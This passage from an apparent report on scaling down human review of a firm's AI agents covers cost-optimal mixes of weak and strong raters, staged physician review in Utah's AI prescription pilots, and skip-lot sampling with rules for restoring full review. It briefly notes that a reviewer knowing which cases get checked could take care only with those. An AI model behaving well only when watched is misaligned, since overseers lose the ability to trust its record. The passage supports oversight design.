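At these prices, quick reviews waste money if the squared correlation is below about a third. A squared correlation of 0.6 is hard to reach. A delegate who objected as often as the owners would have to catch about 79% of their objections and wrongly object to only 2% of the decisions they accept. The firm's predictor catches 32% of their objections.

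The owners' own inconsistency may make 0.6 impossible. If they give the same judgement on a repeated case 90% of the time, neither a delegate nor the predictor can exceed 0.36, and the arrangement would save 2%. Reaching 0.6 would require them to be consistent at least about 94% of the time. It may therefore be better to start by giving the owners more time per case.

The delegates should predict the owners' verdicts rather than give their own, and they shouldn't work for whoever runs the agents. They also shouldn't know which cases the owners will judge too, because they could then be careful only with those.

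### Cost-optimal mixes of weak and strong raters

*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) works out the same trade-off for testing AI models. A weak rater, such as a small model, scores every item. For each item, a random draw determines whether a strong rater, such as a person or a larger model, scores it too. Prediction-powered inference then uses the strong rater's scores to correct the weak ones.

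They prove that the cheapest fixed probability of asking is

√(*c*(weak)/*c*(strong) × *MSE*/(*Var* − *MSE*))

*MSE* is the average squared gap between the two raters' scores, and *Var* is the variance of the strong rater's scores. With the firm's costs of $5 and $50, and an *MSE* of 40% of the variance, the owners should see 26% of the delegates' cases, which is the same ratio of about four to one. The formula assumes that the weak rater scores everything, so it gives a mix of the two raters until the *MSE* reaches 91% of the variance. A firm that could do without delegates should drop them at about 67%.

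A second policy varies the probability from item to item, asking the strong rater more often where the weak one is likely to be wrong. In a test estimating how often GPT-4's answers beat Claude 2.1's, this policy reached a typical error of five percentage points with about 40% of the budget that strong ratings alone would have required.

A firm will probably save less. In that test, each strong rating was the majority of ten verdicts from Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the weak rater was a smaller Google model trained to predict those verdicts. One model can probably imitate another far more closely than an employee can imitate an owner. Angelopoulos and colleagues had also set the probabilities beforehand, using comparisons between other models. When they instead estimated the probabilities from the first 200 items, all of which needed strong ratings, accuracy improved less. The board with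 40 cases a month would take five months to get through 200 items.

In another test, people supplied the strong ratings by judging whether a system's answers were correct and supported by a document. Varying the probability of requesting a strong rating from item to item worked only slightly better than keeping it fixed, because the weak rater's estimated uncertainty differed little between items. A policy based on the weak rater's real mistakes often did much better, so the difficulty is in predicting those mistakes. A fixed probability is sensible for most firms because it requires only two prices and one correlation.

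### Reviewing less after a good record

A third way to save money is to start with heavy review and reduce it as the evidence builds up. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes how Nolla's pilot does this with creams and similar treatments for acne that isn't severe. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For the next 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily afterwards. Physicians then check only a weekly sample.

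This is a reasonable way to order the use of a physician's time. At the start, nobody knows how the system will behave with real patients, and requiring approval in advance can stop a mistake before it reaches a patient. The AI can choose only from treatments approved beforehand, which also limits the harm it can do.

But 100 patients is a small test. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. At 96%, the first 100 prescriptions would produce about four disagreements, which is consistent with a true disagreement rate anywhere from 1% to 10%. The physicians in the first stage are also approving prescriptions the AI has already written, and people tend to go along with suggestions they are shown. Nolla's chief medical adviser is on the team that oversees the pilot.

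Utah's agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions, has longer stages. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) provides for physicians to review every renewal beforehand for the first 250 patients, every renewal afterwards for the next 1,000, and then 5–10% of renewals each month. The company must report separately how often physicians agree with the AI's acceptances and with its refusals. This is useful because wrongly renewing a prescription and wrongly refusing one harm patients in different ways. The review plan makes agreement a benchmark at every stage but sets no figure for it, so the stages are defined by numbers of patients rather than results.

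Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a second phase in which the company samples 10% of cases. For 1,000 renewals, that would mean 100 reviews instead of 1,000. The state's medical licensing board had already called for the programme's immediate suspension.

A fixed percentage is an awkward way to set the number of reviews in the last stage. At 5%, a month with 200 renewals gets ten reviews, which is almost useless, while a month with 20,000 gets 1,000, which may be more than necessary.

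A firm that writes a required result into its schedule has to allow for chance. If it requires at least 98% agreement over the first 250 decisions, a predictor whose true agreement rate is exactly 98% would fail nearly four times in ten, and one whose true rate is 96% would pass about one time in 16.

The cost formula gives a rough idea of how far to reduce the sample as the approval rate rises. If the owners came to approve of 98% of decisions instead of 91.5%, σ would fall from 27.9 points to 14, and the best number of reviews would fall from 394 to 198. An improvement that large justifies halving the sample, but not cutting it to a tenth.

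### Skip-lot inspection and drift after the rate has dropped

Factories have loosened inspection in this way for decades. In 1955 Harold Dodge, an American quality engineer, described skip-lot sampling for goods that arrive in batches. In the version now common, the buyer inspects every batch until a set number in a row have passed, then inspects only a random fraction of later batches. As soon as a batch fails, the buyer goes back to inspecting every one.

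The danger is that the supplier's quality drops just after the buyer starts skipping. The same can happen at the firm, where a reduced sample makes drift much slower to detect. Suppose the owners' objection rate has fallen to 2%, and the auditor returns to full review if the objections in one sample exceed a limit. Each limit in the table gives a false alarm about 2% of the time. The table also shows the chance that a single sample reveals a rise to 6%.

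| Reviews in the sample | Objections that restore full review | Chance of catching a rise to 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 15 | 98% |
| 200 | 9 | 85% |
| 100 | 6 | 56% |
| 50 | 4 | 35% |

If the owners reviewed a batch of 100 decisions every week, they would catch the rise after about two weeks on average. If they had started skipping batches and were reading only one in four, it would take them about seven weeks. By then the agents would have made about 6,600 more objectionable decisions than at the old rate, compared with about 1,600 under weekly review.

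The firm is better off reading 25 cases every week than 100 every fourth week. Skipping a batch saves a factory the work of setting up an inspection, but the firm has no setup work to save by skipping weeks. Both schedules cost the same, but weekly reading covers every week, and a CUSUM chart can add up the evidence from one week to the next.

### Rules for tightening again

The firm should write down the conditions for returning to full review before it reduces review at all, because once the owners are used to ten hours a month they will be inclined to explain away a bad sample. Reducing review should also take more evidence than restoring it. The auditor might require six good months before halving the sample, but return it to its earlier size after a single alarm.

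Some events should restore full review even if the results still look good. The main ones are a new version of the predictor or the agents, a new line of business and a change of owner, because the good results came from the old arrangement. Similarly, under ISO 2859-1, the international standard for inspecting batches, a buyer on reduced inspection returns to normal inspection if a batch fails or production becomes irregular. If every update restored full review, a firm that updates its models every month would never qualify for the smaller sample. That seems right, unless the auditor can show that earlier updates made no difference.

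The auditor can restore the sample from 200 reviews to 400 in randomly chosen months. Using a die roll to choose one month in six adds an average of about 33 reviews a month, which costs $1,700. The auditor should roll the die after the month has ended, as with the sample draw. Each verdict then counts for 250 decisions in a month with 400 reviews and 500 in a month with 200.

After an alarm, the count of good months restarts from zero. If it resumed where it had stopped, a predictor that failed every seventh month could spend most of the year on the smaller sample.
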